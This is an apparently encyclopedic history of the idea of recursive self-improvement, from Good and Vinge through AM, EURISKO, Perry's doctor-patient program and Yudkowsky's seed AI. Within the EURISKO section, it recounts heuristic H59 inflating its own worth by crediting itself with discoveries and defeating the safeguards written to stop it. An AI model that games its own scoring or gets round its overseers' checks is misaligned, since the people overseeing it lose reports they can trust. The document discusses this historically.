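# The origin and early definitions of "recursive self-improvement"

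## The basic idea and the communities that discussed it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system, usually an artificial intelligence, improves its own ability to improve itself. Writers on the future of AI have long associated the idea with very fast growth, in which a machine that is good at designing machines builds a successor that is better at it, and the successor does the same. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the idea in 1965, but "recursive self-improvement" became a defined term only around 2000, among a small group of people who argued by email and published longer work on their own web pages. AI companies use the term today.

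### Three ways to make a program better

Suppose a program sorts a million customer records alphabetically by comparing every record with every other, which takes about half a trillion comparisons. A programmer notices this and rewrites the program with a method that needs about twenty million. The program is now far better, but it did not contribute to the improvement. Its faster sorting doesn't make the programmer more skilled, so the next improvement will take as much thought as this one, and probably more, because the easy gain has already been made.

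Suppose the programmer then hands the job to an optimiser, a second program that makes small changes to the sorter, times each variant and keeps the fastest. The optimiser can make thousands of improvements, each building on the last, but it doesn't improve itself. It keeps trying the same kinds of change, and once it has found the ones that help, the sorter stops getting faster. The process can look like self-improvement from outside, particularly if the two programs come in one package.

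In the third arrangement, the optimiser works on its own code. It finds a better way to choose which changes to try, and the new version then finds changes to the sorter and to itself that the old version would have missed. Only this arrangement is recursive in the sense discussed here, because each gain improves the program that produces the gains. The loop is the same whether the optimiser overwrites its own file or writes a separate, better optimiser that takes over.

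Some cases fall in between. If the optimiser uses the sorter to rank its candidate changes, a faster sorter also makes the optimiser faster, which is a kind of feedback. But if ranking takes one per cent of the optimiser's time, even an instantaneous sorter would speed it up by only about one per cent, and the optimiser would still find the same changes. Much of the later disagreement over what counts as recursive self-improvement concerns how much of a system's ability to make improvements is itself improved.

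Recursive self-improvement (RSI) does not guarantee runaway growth. Suppose the first improvement has size 1 and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is ½, the gains add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, and the total never exceeds 2. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The definition of RSI does not specify *r*, so people who agree on the definition can still expect very different outcomes.

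### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs in four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and hence (since people designed it) better machines than itself.
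4. Those machines could do the same in turn. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good therefore concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

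The parenthesis in the third step is a reconstruction; Good wrote only that the machine "could design even better machines". The argument is also most open to attack here, because a better designer might produce the same machine sooner or more cheaply, yet find the next real advance harder than the last. This is the question of *r* again, and in the famous passage Good wrote "unquestionably" where he needed to give an argument about *r*.

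Good had been using the image of an "explosion" for some years. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, cites a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur once a good enough machine can design a better one. The timeline also includes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata above a critical level of complexity could produce others more complex than themselves, and that this process could also become "explosive".

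In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine can improve on the last without any machine editing its own code or otherwise changing its own workings. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, cast the net wider still. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge would be surprised, the paper adds, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It could come about in four ways:

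- computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Whichever came first, the runaway would follow for the same reason. A greater intelligence makes progress faster, and that progress can include creating a still greater intelligence in less time. Vinge compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run through "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

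Vinge quoted Good's passage in full and credited Good with "the essence of the runaway", but did not think AI was the most likely route to it. Amplifying human intelligence seemed much easier to Vinge because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Of the projects Vinge listed, the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, was moving fastest. On that route, engineers use better tools to build better tools, and no program rewrites itself.

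Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that is better in some way besides speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He also described how the runaway might not happen. If the brain has far more computing power than most researchers then believed, hardware progress might level off before matching it, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing the hardware. The loop of self-improvement would then stall at the design step.

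### What "Singularity" and "takeoff" meant

Vinge's name for the event, the Singularity, caught on, but its meaning drifted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a central figure in these discussions, complained about this to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, after a columnist had defined the Singularity as the rushing pace of change. The version reposted the next year, *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), traced the word from mathematics to black holes, where physicists' models break down, and then to Vinge. He meant that nobody can write a believable future containing beings more intelligent than the author. Other people then began to calculate dates, and the word's meaning moved back towards the mathematical one.

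One of those calculations shows why the infinities were tempting. In it, doubling computing speed takes two years of research, and AIs running on the computers take over that research. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so on paper an endless number of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky admitted to having speculated along these lines "half-seriously". Soon people were calling any graph that went to infinity a Singularity, including a curve fitted to world population that did so in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence. For Yudkowsky the word properly meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction.

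The letter credits Vinge with the first use of the word about the future. Vinge did not claim this, and the 1993 paper quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, and insisted that for the Singularity proper "the superhumanity is the essence". By 2004 the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had helped to found, defined the term by that element alone. Emerson (2004), in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" and listed brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and brain emulation alongside AI as ways to achieve it, so a Singularity in this sense could happen without an intelligence explosion.

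The terms *hard takeoff* and *soft takeoff* describe how quickly intelligence would rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes anything from hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years or longer, though there is no agreed line between them. Vinge leaned towards the fast end, asking what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. Yudkowsky (1999) described a more extreme case in *Re: Singularity?*, replying to a correspondent who expected a "sea of turmoil". He wrote that, given a worldwide network, an AI able to rewrite itself and a nanotechnology laboratory left connected to the Internet, it would all "be over before anyone has time to panic", then added, "Or at least that's the idea". "Foom", a later nickname for a hard takeoff, comes from a 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

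### The lists, the wiki and the Institute

Many of the people who developed a vocabulary for these arguments knew each other from the Extropians email list. The extropians were transhumanists who expected technology to bring indefinite lifespans and greater intelligence. The philosopher Max More wrote their principles and, as he recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, started the Extropy Institute with another graduate student and no money. The list began in 1991, according to lukeprog, and its subscribers came to include the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. When the Institute began to vet newcomers in late 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) objected in *Re: Extropians Mailing List* that barriers would kill the list, which was mainly useful as "a de facto major rendezvous point for futurists".

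Smaller lists split off from it. A post by den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, quotes Mitchell Porter's announcement of a list for discussing "superintelligence". The following April, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced another for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible and had "time, brains, influence, or money" to offer. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000, according to a note added to Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*. It aimed to build a seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that starts below human level and rewrites itself. Much later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

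SL4, a list for more advanced discussion, was running by February 2002. The name stands for Shock Level 4, the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technologies disturb people. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky reminded the extropians in 2000 that a person's level was supposed to be what that person could "take in stride", though nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. SL4 also had a wiki by May 2004, and a chat room that ran on the same machine as the extropian one. According to SL4's chat-room page, there was "considerable overlap" between the users of the two rooms. By 2011 the list was so quiet that a subscriber proposed closing it.

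### What the archives cover

Hardly any of this discussion went through a publisher. The reading list in the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0* starts with Vinge's paper, followed by web pages, including one of Yudkowsky's. Money was part of the reason. Email was free, and it reached everyone who was interested. In May 2004 the Singularity Institute had two confirmed members for its AI project, and Emerson told readers it was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

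The largest surviving body of this discussion is the extropian archive, which contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The archive begins in July 1996. Before that, the list was private, and subscribers needed a poster's permission to forward a message. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, wrote that publishing the early years would require permission from "a ton of people" and concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, suggested that old subscribers repost their best messages. A small amount of material was shared outside the list at the time, such as the traffic statistics that Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded to another list.

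It is uncertain when the list opened to the public. Burch (1998) wrote for the Extropy Institute in August 1998, in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, that subscription fees had ended a little over three years earlier, in 1995. But in August 1996, More presented the end of the list's privacy as news. Perhaps these were two separate steps. lukeprog first wrote that the private period ended in 1998, then acknowledged the mistake after a reader pointed out that the archive had posts from 1996 and 1997.

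There are also later gaps in the record. The old list's archive ends about a year and a half before its successor's begins. Members of Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list were asked to treat any post not marked public as semi-confidential, and not to quote it or discuss it with friends. This second loss probably matters less for the history of a definition, because the list's charter directed debate about the Singularity itself back to the extropians.

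A phrase's first appearance in the archive, in 1998 for example, is its earliest surviving public use, but someone may well have coined it during the five private years or in conversation. A first appearance in the months just after July 1996 is especially weak evidence that the phrase was coined then, because many of the people posting had been talking to each other for years.

Web pages are hard to date because their authors revised them in place. The copy of *The Plan to Singularity* on a third-party mirror is version 1.0.10, carries copyright dates of both 1999 and 2000, and opens with a note calling much of the text obsolete. A sentence in it could date from either year. Archived email is more reliable, but it can also have been altered. The surviving copy of the Institute's May 2004 bulletin lists addresses at a domain the organisation adopted only years later. Someone evidently ran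 a search-and-replace over the messages before the archive software regenerated the pages in July 2013.

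## Self-improving programs before the term existed, 1950s to 1980s

Computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself "since the inception of the field", as Yampolskiy (2015) wrote in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. For a long time they had no fixed name for it and did not all have the same process in mind.

In 1949, von Neumann made an argument about "explosive" automata, in which each machine builds another that is more complex than itself and has "higher potentialities". Arthur Burks edited the argument and published it in 1966. Von Neumann didn't claim that the later automata would be better at designing automata, or say how fast the series would run. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traces his work on self-replication to his search for a way past what he called the "complexity barrier".

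The founders of AI research put self-improvement on the agenda for their first meeting. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. It listed seven aspects of the problem, the fifth of which was "Self-Improvement". In three sentences, McCarthy and colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things "which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this already existed, which they did not name, and that it seemed possible to study the question abstractly too. They treated self-improvement as one of the things an intelligent machine does, like using language or forming abstractions, and did not predict where it would lead.

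Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, predicted in 1966 that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". As the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, the phenomena that people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence would start to appear. So for Minsky, self-improvement comes first and produces intelligence. His prediction is closer to the later idea of RSI than Good's chain of machines designing machines, because a single program improves itself. But Minsky didn't explain what would make the capacity "genuine", and the programs of the next two decades suggest that a genuine capacity was the hard part to achieve.

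### Why AM ran dry

The best-documented early attempt grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that could not change its own rules. Douglas Lenat wrote it in the mid-1970s as a doctoral student at Stanford, and Johnson (1984) interviewed him about it for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. AM explored set theory using heuristics, or rules of thumb. It started with 115 concepts and several hundred heuristics, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". It progressed from sets to the counting numbers, then to arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining numbers that were both odd and even, and the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

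*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes AM's early success partly to luck. AM defined each concept with a few lines of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering the code. Its test for a "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" turns this into a definition of a list of lists. Mathematics fits Lisp unusually well, so these crude changes often produced something meaningful. Once the definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes seldom did.

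AM also needed new heuristics because Lenat had written its rules for sets, and it was now working on numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limit to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. AM did not improve its own heuristics, just as an optimiser might keep improving a sorting program without ever working on itself.

### Heuristics that modify heuristics

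In 1976, Lenat began work on a remedy, a program called EURISKO that would study heuristics as it did any other subject. It stores every concept as a "unit", a record with named slots, including one that rates the concept's worth from 0 to 1,000. Each heuristic is a unit, as is a laser in a war game, so a heuristic that alters units can alter other heuristics or itself. EURISKO therefore needs no separate class of rules about rules.

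For years this failed because each heuristic had only two slots of code, IF and THEN, many of them over a page long, and nearly every change made the rule useless or worse. Lenat divided the code among dozens of narrower slots until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. After that, a small change usually produced a rule that still made sense. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found, which extended the language it used to write its own rules.

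Lenat described one case in detail. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times, and another of its heuristics was to generalise anything with a record of success. EURISKO therefore loosened the test for whether H12 might be relevant by changing an AND to an OR. The new version passed that test much more often but was useful no more often, and EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in that kind of slot. It tried them out, recorded how each performed, and made two permanent. EURISKO got slightly better at writing heuristics, the recursive step that AM could not take, although no fleet design or theorem improved as a result.

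EURISKO did badly when it made deeper changes to itself. Lenat had stored its main control loop as units too, so that the program could rewrite it, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". It did a little better on its ordinary code. Lisp has two equality tests, the quick EQ and the more thorough EQUAL. EURISKO found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and swapped one for the other in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements. Lenat compared large programs to machines with thousands of parts in unstable balance, which almost any random change will upset.

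The scoring system caused a different problem. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. A rising score doesn't prove that a program is getting better if the program can edit how it is scored.

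### What EURISKO's gains led to

EURISKO's best-known success was in the Traveller war game, whose players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. With about 50 design choices per ship and up to 100 ships, nobody could search through every fleet. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and formed general rules that would have predicted the winner. It tested these rules on earlier battles and used those that held up to guide its next changes. After some 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count, it had arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

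The following year's tournament is better evidence of self-improvement, because EURISKO's earlier gains made later ones faster. The organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year this would not have been enough time to find a winning design. But many of EURISKO's general heuristics still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme solutions, and it won again.

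But they did so within a single game and with Lenat's help. About every twelve hours of running time, Lenat went through the new heuristics, deleted those he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He divided the credit for the 1981 win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. The program and Lenat did the optimising together, and Lenat was also learning.

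Lenat came closest to a controlled comparison in a simulation of biological evolution. With random mutations, the simulated animals hardly improved. They improved quickly when EURISKO used rules it had derived from earlier generations, such as changing two traits together if they had changed together in successful animals. Learned heuristics can therefore greatly speed up a search. But Lenat gave this comparison only for the search for better animals, not for the search for better heuristics, where evidence of RSI would have to appear.

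EURISKO's yield in mathematics was small. In about 500 hours of running, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Lenat suspected that too many great mathematicians had already explored the field. He advised choosing unexplored subjects in which a program can run its own experiments. EURISKO's two main successes, a war game and the design of three-dimensional computer chips, fit that description.

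At MIT, Haase (1987) offered another explanation in *Discovery Systems*, which reported on a partial reconstruction of AM and EURISKO. Haase argued that a discovery program must be able to use its own outputs as inputs. If it combines only the concepts it started with, the number of possible new concepts is polynomial in the number of starting concepts (roughly *n*² for *n* concepts combined two at a time), and the program will soon run out. If it can also combine the new concepts, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

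AM's move from sets to numbers illustrates the difference. It came from a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every list of a given length with a standard list of identical marks. Lenat looked at these standard lists and named them "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a few fixed ways of changing a list, and the standard lists had no further structure for it to work on, so AM used it only once. Haase thought heuristics like this contributed significantly to AM's failure. A program must be able to reuse its outputs to keep the loop going, but to make progress it must also search the much larger space well.

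At the time, nobody called this work self-improvement. Lenat called it "learning by discovery", and his paper uses "recursive" only in the ordinary programming sense, for definitions and procedures that refer to themselves. In *Overview of EURISKO*, Greiner (1981) wrote that the program should "adapt itself" to each new field as automatically as possible. Both described a way to make a research program more widely useful, and neither predicted an intelligence explosion.

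### Perry's doctor and patient

Mike Perry finished his doctorate in Colorado in 1984 with a thesis called *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence*, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, and later worked for the cryonics organisation Alcor. He described the project in Alcor's newsletter in 1999, and *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) summarised the article for the extropians. Perry had hoped that a self-improving program would increase its intelligence exponentially and "change the world utterly". He learned only afterwards that Minsky had had the same vision in the 1960s.

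The program could modify an abstract system, measure whether the change had helped, and use heuristics to choose the next change. Perry applied it to itself as follows (the names "doctor" and "patient" are Finney's):

1. The doctor and the patient start as identical copies of a simple program that Perry wrote.
2. The doctor changes the patient's heuristics.
3. The patient works for a fixed time on a test problem, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Its result serves as its "IQ", and the doctor uses this score to decide what to change next.
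4. After a while, a copy of the improved patient overwrites the doctor, and the process starts again.

If a better problem-solver is also a better doctor, each round should go further than the one before. At first, the improved doctor could sometimes find a few changes that the original had missed, but after two or three rounds no doctor could improve its patient any further. In the terms used earlier, *r* was above zero but too small. The test may have contributed to this, because it rewarded skill at problems like route-finding, while the doctor's job was to improve programs. A patient could therefore raise its score without becoming a much better doctor.

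Finney didn't think one deliberately simple program could refute the whole idea, but he drew two lessons from it. One was that the program had reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, though a very different one might be far better. People can easily see this happen to a program much less intelligent than they are, but Finney doubted that they would notice it in a mind equal to their own, or could rule out being stuck in the same way themselves.

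His other lesson was that each improvement made the program more capable but also more complicated to improve again. Finney defined "intelligence gain" as the increase in intelligence divided by the increase in complexity. A program that becomes 50% smarter and 25% more complicated has a gain of 2, and its next step should be easier. One that has to become 20% more complicated to get 10% smarter has a gain of ½, and after two such steps it is 21% smarter but 44% more complicated. For exponential growth, the gain has to stay above 1 from the first crude version to superhuman intelligence, and Finney saw no reason to expect that. He offered no measurements of how complicated Perry's program became, so this is a hypothesis about why it stopped. It does give a reason, missing from Good's argument, why a better designer might still find the next design harder.

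Yudkowsky thought these hypotheses were "far too general and complex" for what was probably a simple program. Later that day he explained both Perry's result and EURISKO's by saying that a limited set of heuristics can make a limited set of improvements. After that, the new heuristics may work faster but can't improve in "qualitatively new ways". Two days later he added that a system unable to recognise a local optimum and think its way out probably couldn't understand its own design, which he required of any successful seed AI. That requirement may be fair, but it doesn't answer Finney's worry that a mind might be stuck without any way of knowing it.

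Perry hoped to resume the work on the far more powerful computers of 1999. If Yudkowsky's explanation was right, with the extra speed the program would mostly have reached the same limit sooner.

### EURISKO as evidence for and against rapid growth

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, suggested that EURISKO might still be "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He considered it more recursive than people or natural selection because it could rewrite even the rules it used to rewrite its rules. Yet each improvement led to too few others, and it "ran out of steam". Yudkowsky compared it to a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) that makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to look for further savings. The total gain rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, but never passes 25%. He thought EURISKO lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge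 that lets people skip most of a search. On this reading, a program that starts with more insight could still improve itself rapidly, despite EURISKO's failure.

Sceptics drew the opposite conclusion from the same program. Some AI researchers call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and the later systems they mention most often are AM and EURISKO, as Hall notes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that all insights "eventually bottom out" as EURISKO's had. Both sides accept that EURISKO shows a closed loop with a few hundred simple rules and a human editor can stall. They disagree about whether a much more capable system would stall too, which EURISKO can't settle.

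Lenat had a third explanation, which was that programs like EURISKO learn slowly because they know so little. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky thought this a waste of Lenat's life. Robin Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and pointed out that it would weaken the case for a hard takeoff, because a program has much less to gain from redesigning itself if knowledge matters more than design.

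## Seed AI on the extropian list, 1996 to 1999

In November 1996, a few months after the extropian archive begins, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages to the list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He described the first as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility" of minds smarter than human ones. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he wrote the page a few months after borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that human history would reach a point "where extrapolation breaks down".

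"Staring into the Singularity" was about a limited kind of self-improvement. Its opening, as Papworth (2005) quoted it in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, is the calculation described earlier, in which AIs take over the research on faster chips and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Using the figures of the day, Yudkowsky arrived at 2021, adding that he'd "like to do it sooner". He may have changed the date between 1996 and the version Papworth quoted.

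In this argument the AIs improve their chips, which makes them faster. They don't rewrite their own programs or learn to think in new ways, so after ten doublings in speed an AI reaches the same ideas as before, but about a thousand times faster. Over the next two years Yudkowsky revised the argument so that the AI improves its own code instead of its hardware.

### "Self-enhancing"

He set out the new version in "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long web page about how to design a mind that could improve itself. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, announced the page to the extropians on 7 September 1998, when it was about half finished. Its alternative titles included "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and "The Art of Seed AIs". This is the earliest known dated use of "seed AI".

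The page began as a reply to Max More, who was certain that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky started listing the properties of an AI that were relevant to this question, and "at about 3 AM realized it should probably be a separate page".

Yudkowsky meant "self-enhancing" in a narrow sense. Replying to Robin Hanson three days later, he described evolution improving humans as "A" being optimised by "B", and a seed AI as "C" being optimised by "C". If people took control of their own genetics, A would improve B and B would improve A, but he thought even that was "vastly different" from the AI's case. Hanson replied that cultures choose what to teach their young and are therefore "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had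 produced culture and larger populations, but their intelligence had not gone on to increase itself.

Yudkowsky also excluded the individual human brain. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a companion page, says that genes produce a process that wires the brain, and that this process may well optimise itself as it runs, but the resulting intelligence never redesigns the wiring. The brain therefore doesn't "self-enhance" and can "only self-optimize a prehuman subsystem". Yudkowsky did not always distinguish the two terms, and by the following summer he was using "self-optimization" for what a seed AI would do.

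### From a crude program to a transhuman one

Yudkowsky imagined an AI made of "domdules", short for domain modules, each with code for handling one kind of thing, such as causality, similarity or the AI's own thoughts. One domdule would handle program code. People have a visual cortex that lets them see a chair without working it out from points of light, but they have nothing comparable for software, so they have to write programs piece by piece. An AI with a "codic cortex" would directly perceive the structure of programs, including its own code.

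Yudkowsky expected such a program to progress in irregular bursts. The largest gap in the design was how the program would form symbols. Once it could do that, it could speed up its existing parts, but it would not understand why they were arranged as they were or how else they might fit together. At this stage it could only "optimize optimizers". He thought EURISKO had stopped at about this point because it could not program new domains for itself.

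Yudkowsky thought the next obstacle, and the main one, was architecture, the program's overall design. An AI that understood its own architecture could give itself abilities it had never had, or write a better AI from scratch. He guessed that this would be the "Transcend Point", after which the AI would "go all the way". He expected the sudden rise to start below human level and continue past it without stopping.

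He thought human level would be no obstacle because programs already did some things far faster than people, and an AI with every human ability would have that speed too. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue. This Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, go blank for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue checked a million moves, and have the answer. In the same way, an AI with a person's programming ability would in practice program much better than a person, and programming was the skill it needed to improve itself.

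Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, described the rise more exactly using three quantities. *Power* is the available computing power, *efficiency* is how well the program turns that power into intelligence, and *intelligence* is the result. Power has a ceiling in the short run, even if that ceiling is the whole Internet, so the loop has to work through efficiency. A more intelligent AI can optimise its code better, which makes it more intelligent still.

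Suppose that one extra unit of intelligence lets the AI find *s* units of efficiency, and that each of those yields *k* units of intelligence. Each gain is then *sk* times the one before, so *sk* is the *r* of the earlier examples. Yudkowsky worked with the slope of efficiency against intelligence, which is *s*, and did not name *k*. When *s* is close to zero, the AI has "bottlenecked". At the Transcend Point, *sk* is at least 1, and the process sustains itself. A "Singularity Point" comes later, when the AI is intelligent enough to increase its power as well, by designing better circuits or nanotechnology. The hardware loop that opened "Staring into the Singularity" had become the last stage of the process.

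Yudkowsky went further than Good by naming the quantity on which the explosion depends, but he didn't show that *sk* ever reaches 1. He called the existence of a Transcend Point "the basic hypothesis of seed AI" and his claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck "just a guess".

Yudkowsky pointed out that, oddly, under his model programmers who designed a less efficient mind would see a sharper jump in its intelligence. If programmers are much worse than nature at designing minds, the first seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to be even crudely intelligent. Once it learned to use that power as efficiently as a brain does, its original intelligence would need only 1% of it, leaving 99% for new uses. If programmers are better than nature, a seed AI might match human intelligence using a tenth of the brain's computing power. It would then have no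 spare power and might stay at human level for years, though Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten.

### The coining of "seed AI"

On 26 November 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that he was "the person who invented the term 'seed AI'". He defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code, and is capable of rewriting" it. Another subscriber, Rob Harris, answered that the term had "certainly got around a bit". A philosophy list had discussed "Seed AI" about eight months earlier, and Harris had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software. Yudkowsky said that he had published the term before that discussion, though the artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning. His earlier announcement came about six months before the philosophy thread, which supports his account but doesn't rule out earlier use by someone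 else.

Yudkowsky applied the term "seed AI" more loosely than he defined it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written at about the same time, he called EURISKO "the best existing example of a seed AI". EURISKO could rewrite parts of its code, but its bugs showed that it hardly understood the code it was rewriting. The *Plan* describes a seed AI by what it would achieve. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

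Yudkowsky contributed the name "seed AI" and a proposed design, but Good had already described a chain of machines building smarter machines in 1965. Some readers later asked whether the idea was really Yudkowsky's, and pointed to Karl Schroeder's 2000 novel *Ventus*, in which people build a machine that knows how to build a smarter one, which builds another, until the machines are so far beyond their makers that people call them gods. Researchers in the novel also send "Wind seeds" to another world, where they grow in unexpected ways. Schroeder may well have arrived at this independently, but the novel came out more than a year after Yudkowsky's announcement, so it does not affect who named "seed AI".

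In November 1999, Yudkowsky did not claim to have coined "recursive self-improvement". He usually wrote "self-enhancing" in his messages from these years, and his wording was still changing when he published a new version of the page in May 2000. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the extropians that the page explained how to build a "self-improving or 'seed' AI". In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he wrote "self-modifying" instead. Much later, *Seed AI*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum he founded, defined a seed AI as the starting point for a "recursively self-improving" one. Evidence that Yudkowsky coined "seed AI" is not evidence that he coined "recursive self-improvement", although this definition makes the two terms look like a single coinage.

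### What it would mean for a program to understand itself

Harris's second question about the definition was "How are you going to make a program 'understand'?" Yudkowsky replied with a link to "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing" (RNUI), a section of "Coding a Transhuman AI".

The sorting program from the earlier example illustrates the sequence, though the example is not Yudkowsky's. An AI *represents* the program when it holds the code in a form that shows what the code does, which is to compare every record with every other. It *notices* that ten times as many records take a hundred times as long. It *understands* that the program is slow because it does not use what earlier comparisons established. Then it *invents* a method that uses those results. EURISKO could represent its own rules and notice which scored well, but when it swapped equality tests in its code, it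 could not predict which swaps would work.

Yudkowsky had explained the difference between representing and understanding in an argument with another extropian, Damien Sullivan. Sullivan held that people can understand any process a computer can run, because they could work through it with a sharp pencil and a very large piece of paper. Yudkowsky answered that someone can follow the steps without understanding the whole, since you could even train a dog to move the tokens of a computation around. He added that a brain with some hundred trillion connections can't hold in mind the overall behaviour of a program with a quintillion states, even if the person patiently works through the pieces. On his account, understanding therefore needs further mental processes that work on the representation. This is a reasonable account of what "understanding" means, but it doesn't answer Harris's question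 of how to give a program those processes.

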